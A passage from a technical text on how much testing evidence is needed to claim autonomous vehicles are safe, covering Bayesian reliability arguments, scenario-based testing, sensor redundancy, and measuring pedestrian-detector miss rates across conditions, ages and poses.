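The last column is calculated without assuming a perfect record. It gives the distance a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it. This distance grows very quickly as the fleet's rate approaches the human rate, because smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

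They consider even these figures optimistic because the calculations assume that the human rate is known and constant. Police records miss many injuries and crashes. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could spend a decade trying to match a rate that has since fallen.

Measuring crashes takes less driving than measuring deaths, as the table shows, but it directly supports only claims about crashes. A low rate of scraped bumpers is weak evidence about a rare failure to detect a person at 50 km/h, since the two may have quite different causes. A developer who infers one from the other needs an argument connecting them. Counting missed pedestrians, which are much more common than deaths, would also take less driving, but the developer would still need an argument connecting those misses to deaths.

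Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before launch through test driving alone, and the arithmetic supports this. The 100-car fleet they assumed now looks small, since Waymo alone has passed 200 million fully autonomous miles. But driverless service already exposes other road users to the risk that testing before launch was supposed to measure.

### What a clean record predicts

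The problem is older than automated driving. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were thinking of requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for equipment on civil aircraft. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

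t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For 95% confidence, the prediction can cover only one nineteenth of the time already observed, which here is about 53 hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine.

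Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that might close the gap. A developer can point to a good track record, but if a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand should put its chance of succeeding again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves an 8% chance that the method fails on the next project.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures often, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

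Very reliable systems do exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite telephone switches that, as years of use in many copies showed, had at most three minutes' downtime a year. Their limit applies to the reliability anyone can justifiably claim before such use. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) hold that their message is still valid but reject the fixed numerical ceilings that others had read into it. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and they noted that doubts about the test equipment, and about how it distinguishes correct from incorrect results, matter more as the number of tests grows.

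### Adding what the assessor already knows

If test results alone are too weak to support a safety claim, an assessor can try to combine them with other knowledge. Bayes' theorem does this by updating a prior, a probability assigned to every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors can seldom justify a prior in that much detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those details.

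Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires less. In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed, the assessor names an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the claim p, and a probability c that the system already meets it. A lower limit on the achievable failure rate completes the description. Infinitely many priors fit it, and the method calculates confidence under the one least favourable to the claim. When testing produces no failures, this worst prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Each mile without a failure then shifts the odds a little towards the better rate:

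odds after n miles = c/(1 − c) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19(1 − c)/c) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at one hundredth of it. They compared a weak prior belief of 10% with a strong one of 90%, and the formula supplies the other two rows:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed to show they are at least as safe |
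|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds would ask for close to RAND's 275 million miles. A strong prior cuts the distance to a quarter. This is dangerous because, as the last row shows, someone who is already 95% sure that the goal has been met needs no road tests at all. CBI guards against careless assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it can't show whether c is justified. No amount of driving will support a claim stronger than the engineering goal.

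Zhao and colleagues suggest basing c on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has worked out how to support a strong enough prior for the safety levels people want from these vehicles. Such a subsystem also depends on perception's output, as Waymo's onboard check of trajectories does. A partial explanation of the network could also contribute to c if someone could turn it into a defensible number.

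The method is much stricter after a failure. After one death, an assessor with the strong prior needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

One practical response is to launch gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' argument that this practice, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", is inevitable because safety claims made before launch have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. The developer starts with little exposure, uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate how likely the fleet is to avoid failure over a limited period ahead, and increases exposure as the fleet accumulates operation without failures. This limits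 the early risk but still exposes people on the road to some of it.

### Repeated scenes and thin records

The calculations so far treat trials as independent, but trials in driving data rarely are. A hundred successive images of one encounter with a pedestrian are much closer to one trial than to 100. Miles driven during a month of dry weather also resemble one another.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent, conservative confidence first rises as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls, eventually towards zero. A long run without failures could mean that the software is reliable or that conditions stayed easy, and under the least favourable prior the second explanation gradually becomes the more probable one. *Demonstrating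 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related and surprising result, that confidence can eventually approach certainty when the tests include some failures. These are worst-case results and do not make failures desirable, but they do mean that variety in the driving matters as well as distance.

The records also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a checker that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor who applies CBI to the total count may think the result is cautious when it is optimistic.

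In one example, the checker gets about 900 billion classifications right and then makes a mistake. An analysis that allows for both kinds of failure requires around 10 trillion further correct classifications to restore the lost confidence, a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the difference between them. If the assessor cannot rule out that one kind of failure is practically impossible, no number of further correct classifications is enough. These numbers are far beyond any real test programme, but ignoring the difference between kinds of failure is a common mistake. CBI does not prevent it, because its results are conservative only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies.

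### Risk per scenario

A mile on an empty motorway and a mile past a school at closing time count equally in RAND's figures. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, measure the probability of failure per scenario instead. This is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in service. They write it as θ, which here has nothing to do with the parameters of a network. If testers divide the ODD into conditions numbered i, then

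θ = Σ θ_i · Op_i

Op_i, taken from the operational profile, is the share of real scenarios that fall under condition i, and θ_i is the failure rate within that condition. This sum leaves out the severity of the harm, which the risk sum for the safety case includes.

Suppose an ODD has three conditions:

| Condition | Share of driving (Op_i) | Failure rate (θ_i) | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
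| Clear daylight | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unlit road in heavy rain | 1% | 10⁻³ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **All driving** | **100%** | | **about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵** |

The rarest condition accounts for about 85% of the risk. Making perception perfect in clear daylight would remove less than 8% of it.

Random testing would probably miss the problem. Only about 100 of 10,000 random scenarios would be on an unlit road in heavy rain, and there is an 89% chance that all 10,000 would pass. The tester could then claim with 95% confidence that θ is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is true, but that bound is 25 times the actual value. If the tester instead ran 3,000 scenarios in the rarest condition, about three failures would be likely.

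The same example shows why full coverage does not provide a risk figure. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions that have been tested. One test in each of the three conditions gives 100% coverage, and this system would pass all three tests 99.9% of the time. Those passes would give almost no information about the θ_i and none about the Op_i. If wet nights rose from 1% of driving to 2%, θ would nearly double to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ while coverage stayed at 100%.

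Zhao and colleagues add that testers must divide continuous quantities, such as speed or rainfall, into ranges, and there is no natural place to divide them. Two testers could therefore report different coverage for the same tests. Coverage is still useful for finding conditions that nobody has tested. To estimate risk, testers also need a measured operational profile and enough trials to estimate the failure rate in each condition. Roadworks and new roads change this profile over time.

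### Random driving or chosen scenarios

Developers mostly prefer scenario-based testing, in which they choose or generate difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues show that, surprisingly, this can be less efficient than waiting.

Their model contains a single defect, which causes failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. Testers run t scenarios, and if any of them exposes the defect, engineers repair it perfectly. With random testing, the defect survives with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure rate afterwards is

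q(1 − q)^t

With chosen scenarios, each test has some other probability d of exposing the defect, and the expected failure rate becomes

q(1 − d)^t

Chosen scenarios are better only if d is greater than q, that is, if the testers' choices trigger the defect more often than ordinary driving does. Let q be 10⁻⁴ and t be 10,000:

| Method | Chance that one test exposes the defect | Expected failure rate afterwards |
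|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Well-chosen scenarios | 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Badly chosen scenarios | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Well-chosen test scenarios reduce the expected failure rate to about one eight-thousandth of what random testing leaves, but poorly chosen ones hardly reduce it, even though they take as much work and may seem very demanding to the testers.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a defect that occurs in only one type of scenario, with testers dividing their tests equally among all the types. With 100 types and 10,000 tests, each type gets 100. Equal division is better than random testing if the type with the defect makes up 0.1% of driving, because random testing would give that type only about ten tests. If it makes up 10% of driving, random testing is better because it would give that type about 1,000.

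For perception, d depends on how well testers can guess what will cause the network to make errors. Random driving doesn't rely on their guesses. A partial explanation of the network might improve those guesses, but whether it does has to be tested empirically, because it can't be derived from the model.

Assuming a perfect repair also makes both methods look better than they are, since retraining a network can introduce new weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini warned in their 1993 paper that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and most models of debugging assume that repairs succeed.

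Finding defects and estimating risk are separate tasks. A count of failures in hand-picked scenarios doesn't estimate θ, because testers deliberately choose scenarios where failure is likely. They can correct for this if they know how much they have over-represented each situation. For example, if they tested wet nights 50 times as often as these occur in service, each failure there should count as one fiftieth. This method, called importance sampling, makes the estimate reflect the operational profile and can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Most such tests run in simulators, which adds uncertainty because the simulators may be inaccurate.

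### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy offers another way to reduce the burden. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued for redundant sensing on these grounds. Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, and it misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

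10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Testing the pair directly to a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million encounters without a joint miss. Testing each channel to a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ takes only 30,000, and the same encounters can be used for both. This reduces the number of encounters by a factor of 10,000 without requiring an explanation of either network.

Everything depends on independence. A common cause is a single condition that makes both channels fail together, such as dense spray that obscures the camera's view and scatters the lidar's laser light. The next table shows what happens if some share of each channel's misses has a common cause and the rest are independent:

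| Share of misses with a common cause | Probability that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | about 10⁻⁵ |

A share of 1% sounds small, but it makes joint misses 100 times as frequent.

To show with 95% confidence that the second channel also fails in less than 1% of the first channel's misses, testers would have to collect about 300 misses by the first channel and find that the second worked every time. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, that takes 3 million encounters. The claim of 10⁻⁸ requires showing that the share is below roughly 0.01%, which would take 30,000 misses. Collecting them would take 300 million encounters, the amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

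Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about software written in several versions by separate teams. Experiments had shown that such diversity improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason is that different teams make similar mistakes. A subtler reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. If version A fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so version B is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams had no contact.

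The three driving conditions from the earlier example show how large this effect can be. If two channels both have the failure rates from that example and fail independently within each condition, multiplying their overall rates gives a joint failure probability of (1.2 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The correct calculation squares the rate within each condition and then averages the results, which gives 10⁻⁸. This is about 70 times higher, even without spray hitting both sensors at the same moment. Nearly all of it comes from wet, unlit roads, where both channels are weak.

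Channels based on different physics should do better than two copies of the same camera, because a dark coat that hides someone from a camera may not hide them from radar. If the conditions that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, the pair can miss fewer pedestrians than the product of their separate miss rates would predict. The design therefore deserves credit, but engineers have to measure how much. They also have to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it will miss fewer pedestrians but respond to the false alarms of both channels, and needless hard braking is also dangerous.

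### What an update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume a fixed system, but developers keep changing their driving software. On a strict view, distance driven before an update no longer counts. Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *SCEML*, cite a requirement of almost 8 billion kilometres to show that automated vehicles fail less often than human drivers, and say that all the driving has to be repeated if the software changes.

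RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer updated the software monthly and discarded the earlier record, a month without crashes could support a claim that the current version matches the human crash rate, but not that it matches the human injury rate. To collect 275 million miles without a death in a month, the developer would need around 15,000 cars driving day and night.

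Most updates are meant to improve the system, so discarding all earlier test results seems too severe. If a developer has a record of steady improvement, statistical models can extrapolate it. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues applied several such models to 51 months of Waymo's tests, during which control passed to the human driver 528 times. After correcting the models for past bias, they estimated a median distance of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next of these disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims about rare, serious failures. The latest change may have made the system much worse despite the earlier trend, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

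An assessor can reuse some of the old evidence after a change if there are grounds to believe that safety has not got worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90%.

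Those 1,000 old scenarios are worth only about 120 new ones, even though the change from winter to summer leaves the software as it was and probably makes the driving easier. Further winter driving adds less and less, because its benefit is limited by how sure the assessor is that summer is no worse. The method does not yet cover software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work.

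Other work has begun to address changes to the system itself. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) starts from an assessor's prior confidence that the system is free of faults. That starting point is plausible for a small, verified safety monitor, but hard to defend for a perception network that everyone expects to make some errors. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates, and they count both further training and a change in a decision threshold as significant.

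Perception is easier to retest than driving as a whole, because developers can run stored sensor recordings through the updated network and compare its outputs with the old one's. If they replay 30,000 randomly sampled pedestrian encounters and the new network misses none that the old one handled correctly, the 3/p rule lets them claim with 95% confidence that the update causes new misses in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. They need fresh recordings for each claim, because a network that engineers have repeatedly adjusted to pass the same 30,000 encounters may do worse on others. Replay also can't show how the whole car would behave after an update, since a different output might have made the car brake earlier and record a different scene.

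## Test sets divided by operating condition

To estimate a failure rate for each driving condition, testers divide a set of labelled images by condition. Developers usually break the description of the operational design domain (ODD) into attributes such as rain or street lighting, give each attribute a few values, and collect images for the combinations. People label the objects in the images. Testers then run the network on the images and compute a separate score for each slice, a part of the test set that shares a stated property, such as pedestrians at night in rain.

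### From a hazard to a list of attributes

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work through the first steps for an automated valet parking system, which drives a car from a drop-off point to a free space. They start with a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian. A fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, then leads them to conditions that could make the detector fail or lengthen the braking distance. Each condition becomes an attribute with numerical limits. These are some of them:

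| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light (under 0.25 cm per hour), moderate (0.25 to 0.77), heavy (0.77 or more) |
| Fog | Five grades, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres |
| Snow | Light (visibility of at least 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Speed of the car | Low (under 31 km/h), medium (31 to 60), high (above 60) |

Without defined limits for each condition, two testers could count different images as "heavy rain". The standards body ASAM has the same aim for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs that should let simulation software determine the limits of what to test.

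These limits follow human conventions about weather, and a network's behaviour need not change at exactly 0.77 cm of rain per hour. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refine them with decision trees, which learn if-then rules from simulated runs. Some of the rules are odd. For small sun angles, one rule classifies the car as inside its ODD when vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux and outside when it is brighter. That could reflect a real effect, such as glare, or an accident of the simulated runs, and an engineer can't tell which from the rule.

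### A million combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with four values each. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

One image of each combination would make a very large test set but provide almost no information about failure rates. Under the 3/p rule, supporting a miss rate below 1% in every combination would require about 300 images of each, or more than 300 million in total. Excluding impossible combinations, such as heavy snow in a covered car park, reduces that total slightly.

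Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a weaker requirement that testers can meet. Under k-projection coverage, testers consider every choice of k attributes and ask whether the test set contains each combination of their values. For n attributes with v values each, the number of items to cover is

C(n, k) · vᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. With k = 2 this is pairwise coverage, so "night" must appear at least once with "heavy rain", once with "motorway" and so on, but not necessarily with both at once. For the ten attributes, the requirement shrinks as follows:

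| What the test set must contain | Items to cover | Lower limit on the number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Every combination of three attributes | 7,680 | 64 |
| Every combination of two attributes | 720 | 16 |
| Every single value | 40 | 4 |

The limits are so low because each image has a value for all ten attributes and therefore covers 45 pairs. No set of 16 images covers all the pairs in this case, but a few dozen well-chosen ones do. Covering pairs instead of full combinations saves more images as the ODD grows. For 20 attributes with three values each, Cheng and colleagues count about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. *nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which presents software for this analysis, reports a small driving example in which six images reach a pairwise coverage of 32/57, or 56%.

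A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss failures that require three conditions together. At the crossing described earlier, the detector failed when a dark coat, a missing street lamp and a wet road occurred together. A set of thirty images can contain at most 3,600 of the 7,680 three-way combinations, so even with perfect pairwise coverage it would lack more than half of them.

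A pair of values that appears once in the test set also gets only one trial. Cheng and colleagues let testers give each value a weight, and the product of a pair's weights is the number of images required for that pair. If "night" and "rain" each have a weight of 3, the test set needs nine images of rainy nights. Both the weights and the list of attributes depend on judgement. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one study of lane detection that chose its key factors with the analytic hierarchy process, a method for turning expert comparisons into a ranking. If the experts leave out an attribute, coverage can still reach 100%.

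### Dividing the risk as well as the images

None of this determines how well the network must perform in each slice. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for cognitive systems, tried to derive that from the risk a vehicle may pose. They first break the acceptable risk down into numerical targets for the individual deep-learning components. They then split the input space along the dimensions of a very fine-grained ODD, which they call a micro-ODD (μODD). Because full coverage is infeasible, they distribute the testing over the parts according to risk. The method also relates the required coverage and statistical confidence to safety integrity levels.

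Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car may hit at most one pedestrian in 10 million hours because of perception errors, and that it encounters a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours. Perception as a whole may then miss at most one pedestrian in a million encounters. If lidar detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians the camera network misses, the camera network may miss at most one in 1,000.

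Now divide the ODD into three parts and give each a third of the permitted risk. Let a miss on an unlit road in heavy rain count ten times as heavily, because the car would brake later and hit harder:

| Part of the ODD | Share of encounters | Severity weight | Highest permitted miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 | 0.037% | 8,100 |
| Rain or dusk | 9% | 1 | 0.37% | 810 |
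| Unlit road in heavy rain | 1% | 10 | 0.33% | 900 |

The wet, unlit road accounts for 1% of encounters but gets about 9% of the tests. The whole programme takes 9,810 encounters, more than three times the 3,000 that would support the average target of one in 1,000. Dividing the tests this way has a major benefit, because good results in easy conditions can no longer make up for bad ones elsewhere. But finer divisions require more testing. With equal severity and equal shares of the risk, dividing an ODD into 1,000 parts would multiply the testing by 1,000. When a developer advertises thousands of micro-domains, reviewers should therefore ask how many trials each one got.

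The first step is the least certain, because the figure of 999 in 1,000 assumes that somebody has measured how often the lidar and the camera fail together. The target itself is also open to question. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a later Fraunhofer paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. Kurzidem had also worked on the μODD method, yet this paper says it is "impossible to derive definite safety requirements" for a model's performance. It recommends starting with an incomplete specification and revising it as tests expose weaknesses. The two papers are compatible if the numerical targets are provisional, but then meeting them is weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests.

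Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Sensors* still offers to divide the operational design domain for companies by the factors that influence an AI component's performance. This is the right principle, but applying it requires knowing what those factors are.

Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested the software of a shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of a Munich yard. They restricted the domain to one manoeuvre in clear weather around midday and ran 56 tests. They represented every obstacle as a cube with edges of up to 3 metres, rather than listing specific obstacles such as rabbits, people and fallen branches.

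The locomotive stopped for cubes smaller than about 2 metres, but its detection of larger cubes flickered or failed, which few testers would have guessed. In other runs it stopped for obstacles that were safely on the neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 km of curving route with only 27 points. Schäfer and Cichon traced the missed cubes to the default settings of a program that groups lidar points into objects, which is ordinary code and not a neural network. If it had been a network, the same tests would have revealed the failure, but there would have been no setting to correct. Cubes are also little use for testing a camera network trained to recognise people, because its response depends on what a person looks like.

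### Scores that reflect danger

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually adds false boxes. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one number.

A car, however, runs at one confidence threshold at a time. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when they accepted every box and 61% when they required a confidence of 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate rose from 1% to 11%. A developer who reports only average precision does not show which miss rate applies on the road.

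To correct for the equal weight that average precision gives near and distant pedestrians, testers can score separately those with a short time to collision, which for a person standing in the car's path is

time to collision = distance / speed

At 50 km/h, four seconds correspond to about 56 metres. Imagine two detectors tested on 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path, 100 of whom are less than four seconds away:

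| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among 900 pedestrians at least four seconds away | 30 | 98 |
| Missed among 100 pedestrians less than four seconds away | 20 | 2 |
| Overall miss rate | 5% | 10% |
| Miss rate at less than four seconds | 20% | 2% |

If their false alarms are similar, average precision will normally favour detector A. Detector B is the one to put in a car.

Another useful metric counts encounters in which the detector misses a person over several consecutive frames. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 encounters of 20 frames each, recorded at ten frames per second, and each misses 200 of the 2,000 frames, or 10%. The first misses two separate frames in every encounter, gaps that a tracker can bridge. The second misses all 20 frames in ten encounters and none in the rest. If five misses in a row count as a failure, the first detector fails in no encounters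 and the second in ten. Five frames last half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

Such metrics require a decision about which people the network must detect. For the German project on driverless trains, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *safe.trAIn* a working assumption that the network should not miss people who are 36 pixels tall in the image, but may miss those under 30 pixels. They add that distant people can still be relevant to safety and that safety engineers and AI specialists have to set the limit together. At the distance where an adult of 1.8 metres is 36 pixels tall, a child of 1.1 metres is only 22 pixels tall, so the rule would allow the network to miss the child but not the adult.

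### Children, side views and wheelchairs

Waymo's Californian ODD doesn't divide pedestrians by age, and there would be no reason to do so if detectors found everyone equally well.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, showed that they do not. They took four collections of street images, had people label 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children, and ran eight published detectors on them. These are the results for four of the detectors and the average of all eight:

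| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

The two detectors with the lowest miss rates had the largest relative gaps between children and adults. They also missed fewer children than the other detectors did, but by a much smaller factor than for adults. The gap would barely affect an overall score, because only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children. For Faster R-CNN, missing a quarter of the children raises the overall miss rate from 5.2% to about 5.9%.

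The detectors' average miss rate rose from 41% by day to 63% at night for children, and from 19% to 38% for adults. The night figure for children is rough because the dedicated night-time collection contains only 68 of them. Some differences appear only when testers combine attributes. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average between people with light and dark skin.

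Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested three versions of the 2025 detector YOLOv12 and five older pedestrian detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They divided people by pose and did not test age. The detectors were worse at finding people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. People crossing a car's path are typically side-on to it, and people with their legs together are often standing still, perhaps at the kerb.

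Recent detectors therefore still perform unevenly, including on poses that matter a great deal. It is unclear whether the gap between children and adults persists, because there appears to be no comparable test of age on detectors from 2025 and 2026. All these results come from published camera networks. A robotaxi with lidar and privately collected training data may do much better, and its developer could show whether it does by publishing its scores for children.

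Testers can compute such scores only for labelled properties. Public datasets typically put people who use wheelchairs or walking frames into broad classes such as "pedestrian", so testers cannot calculate a separate miss rate for them. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, distinguishes nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids.

Poor performance on one slice of a test set doesn't reveal its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because small bodies produce small bounding boxes, and they show that missed pedestrians of all ages tend to have small boxes. If size were the only reason, detectors should miss children and adults with equally tall boxes at the same rate, which can be tested without access to the network's internals. Gannamaneni, in *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, warns that poor performance on one property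 may come from several acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion. An engineer who misidentifies the property responsible may therefore add training images that don't improve the detector.

### Where the division runs out

An ODD could name the wheelchair and the child, but much of what affects a network has no name. Abrecht and colleagues describe an intersection that planners can specify by its lanes, signs and road users. For a camera network, the specification would also need the colour and texture of everything in view, and the possibilities at the pixel level are practically infinite. They advise using the ODD to guide where and when to record, and recording on real roads in varied conditions so that the unspecified details enter the data by chance. This random sampling is sensible, but it only captures details that are common enough to turn up.

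Experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework that derives them from data alone. The framework could find combinations of conditions that experts overlook, but it would still miss any condition that nobody recorded.

Even large collections can contain few images of rare conditions. Among the images that Li and colleagues sorted by weather, only 277, about 7%, showed rain, and too few showed fog or snow to analyse. If the same proportion of the 591 children were in the rain, there would be about 40. A miss rate estimated from 40 children is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. To support a claim that the miss rate in rain is below 1%, a system would have to detect about 300 children in the rain without missing any.

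Labelling introduces its own errors, even for an ODD attribute as basic as rain. For 1,856 of 5,933 images, neither of the two people labelling the weather nor the arbitrator could say with confidence whether it was raining. Missing object labels are more dangerous. Suppose that ten of 1,000 pedestrians are so dark that the labellers overlook them, and that the network misses the same ten. The test records no misses among the 990 labelled pedestrians, although the true miss rate is 1%. Adding more images labelled in the same way won't reveal this common-cause failure of labeller and network. Labelling from lidar or from later frames, when the person is closer, can help.

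Leakage between training and test data can affect scores on individual slices as well as overall scores. Khoshkdahan and colleagues combined the training and validation images of their dataset because the official test labels are not available. That gave them far more pedestrians to study, but any detector trained on those images would look better than it is, and its performance might also look more even across poses.

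Finally, road traffic changes after a test set is complete. If an older detector labels an electric scooter's rider as a pedestrian, prediction software may assign the rider a walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second when the true speed is 5.6 metres per second (20 km/h). A test set built before scooters became common has no slice that could reveal this failure, even though its measured coverage is still 100%.

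Adding the scooter to the plan is easy. In the example with ten attributes, a fifth value for one of them adds 262,144 combinations of all ten attributes but only 36 pairs of values. It is harder to notice that the new value is needed, and then to collect and label enough images of scooters at night, in rain and partly hidden by parked cars.

### Searching the fleet and searching the errors

Developers address these limits in two main ways, one of which is to search a large fleet's recordings for rare situations. If a wheelchair user crosses an unlit road in front of a car once in 100,000 miles, the 200 million miles that Waymo has driven would contain about 2,000 such encounters, with more variety than any staged test programme could match.

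Search software can help find those encounters by looking for hard braking, disagreement between camera and lidar, or scenes that resemble an example. A larger network that does not have to run in real time can also reprocess the recordings. These methods work well for people whom at least one sensor or network detected, but they may not find a person whom every sensor and network missed and who stepped out of the way in time. Selecting scenes by disagreement also distorts how often each kind of scene appears, so a failure rate estimated from them needs the same correction as one estimated from hand-picked scenarios.

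The other answer is automatic slice discovery, in which software groups a network's errors by shared properties and reports the groups with unusually many errors. It can find weak slices that no expert listed. Weiß and colleagues describe related work on trains, in which analysts searched for systematic weaknesses with an interactive tool called ScrutinAI. The analysts found missed pedestrians in crowded street scenes and weak performance in inner cities. They passed the difficult cases to the developers and suggested that the safety engineers might exclude inner-city areas from the ODD. A regional railway may be able to accept that restriction, but a robotaxi company can't exclude crowded streets without giving up most of its business, and no company can exclude children from its ODD.

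Searching through many slices also produces false discoveries. If software tests all 720 pairs from the earlier example at the usual 5% significance level, it will flag about 36 by chance even if the network performs equally well on all of them. Testers therefore have to confirm each suspected weakness on new images, which are scarcest for the rare slices.

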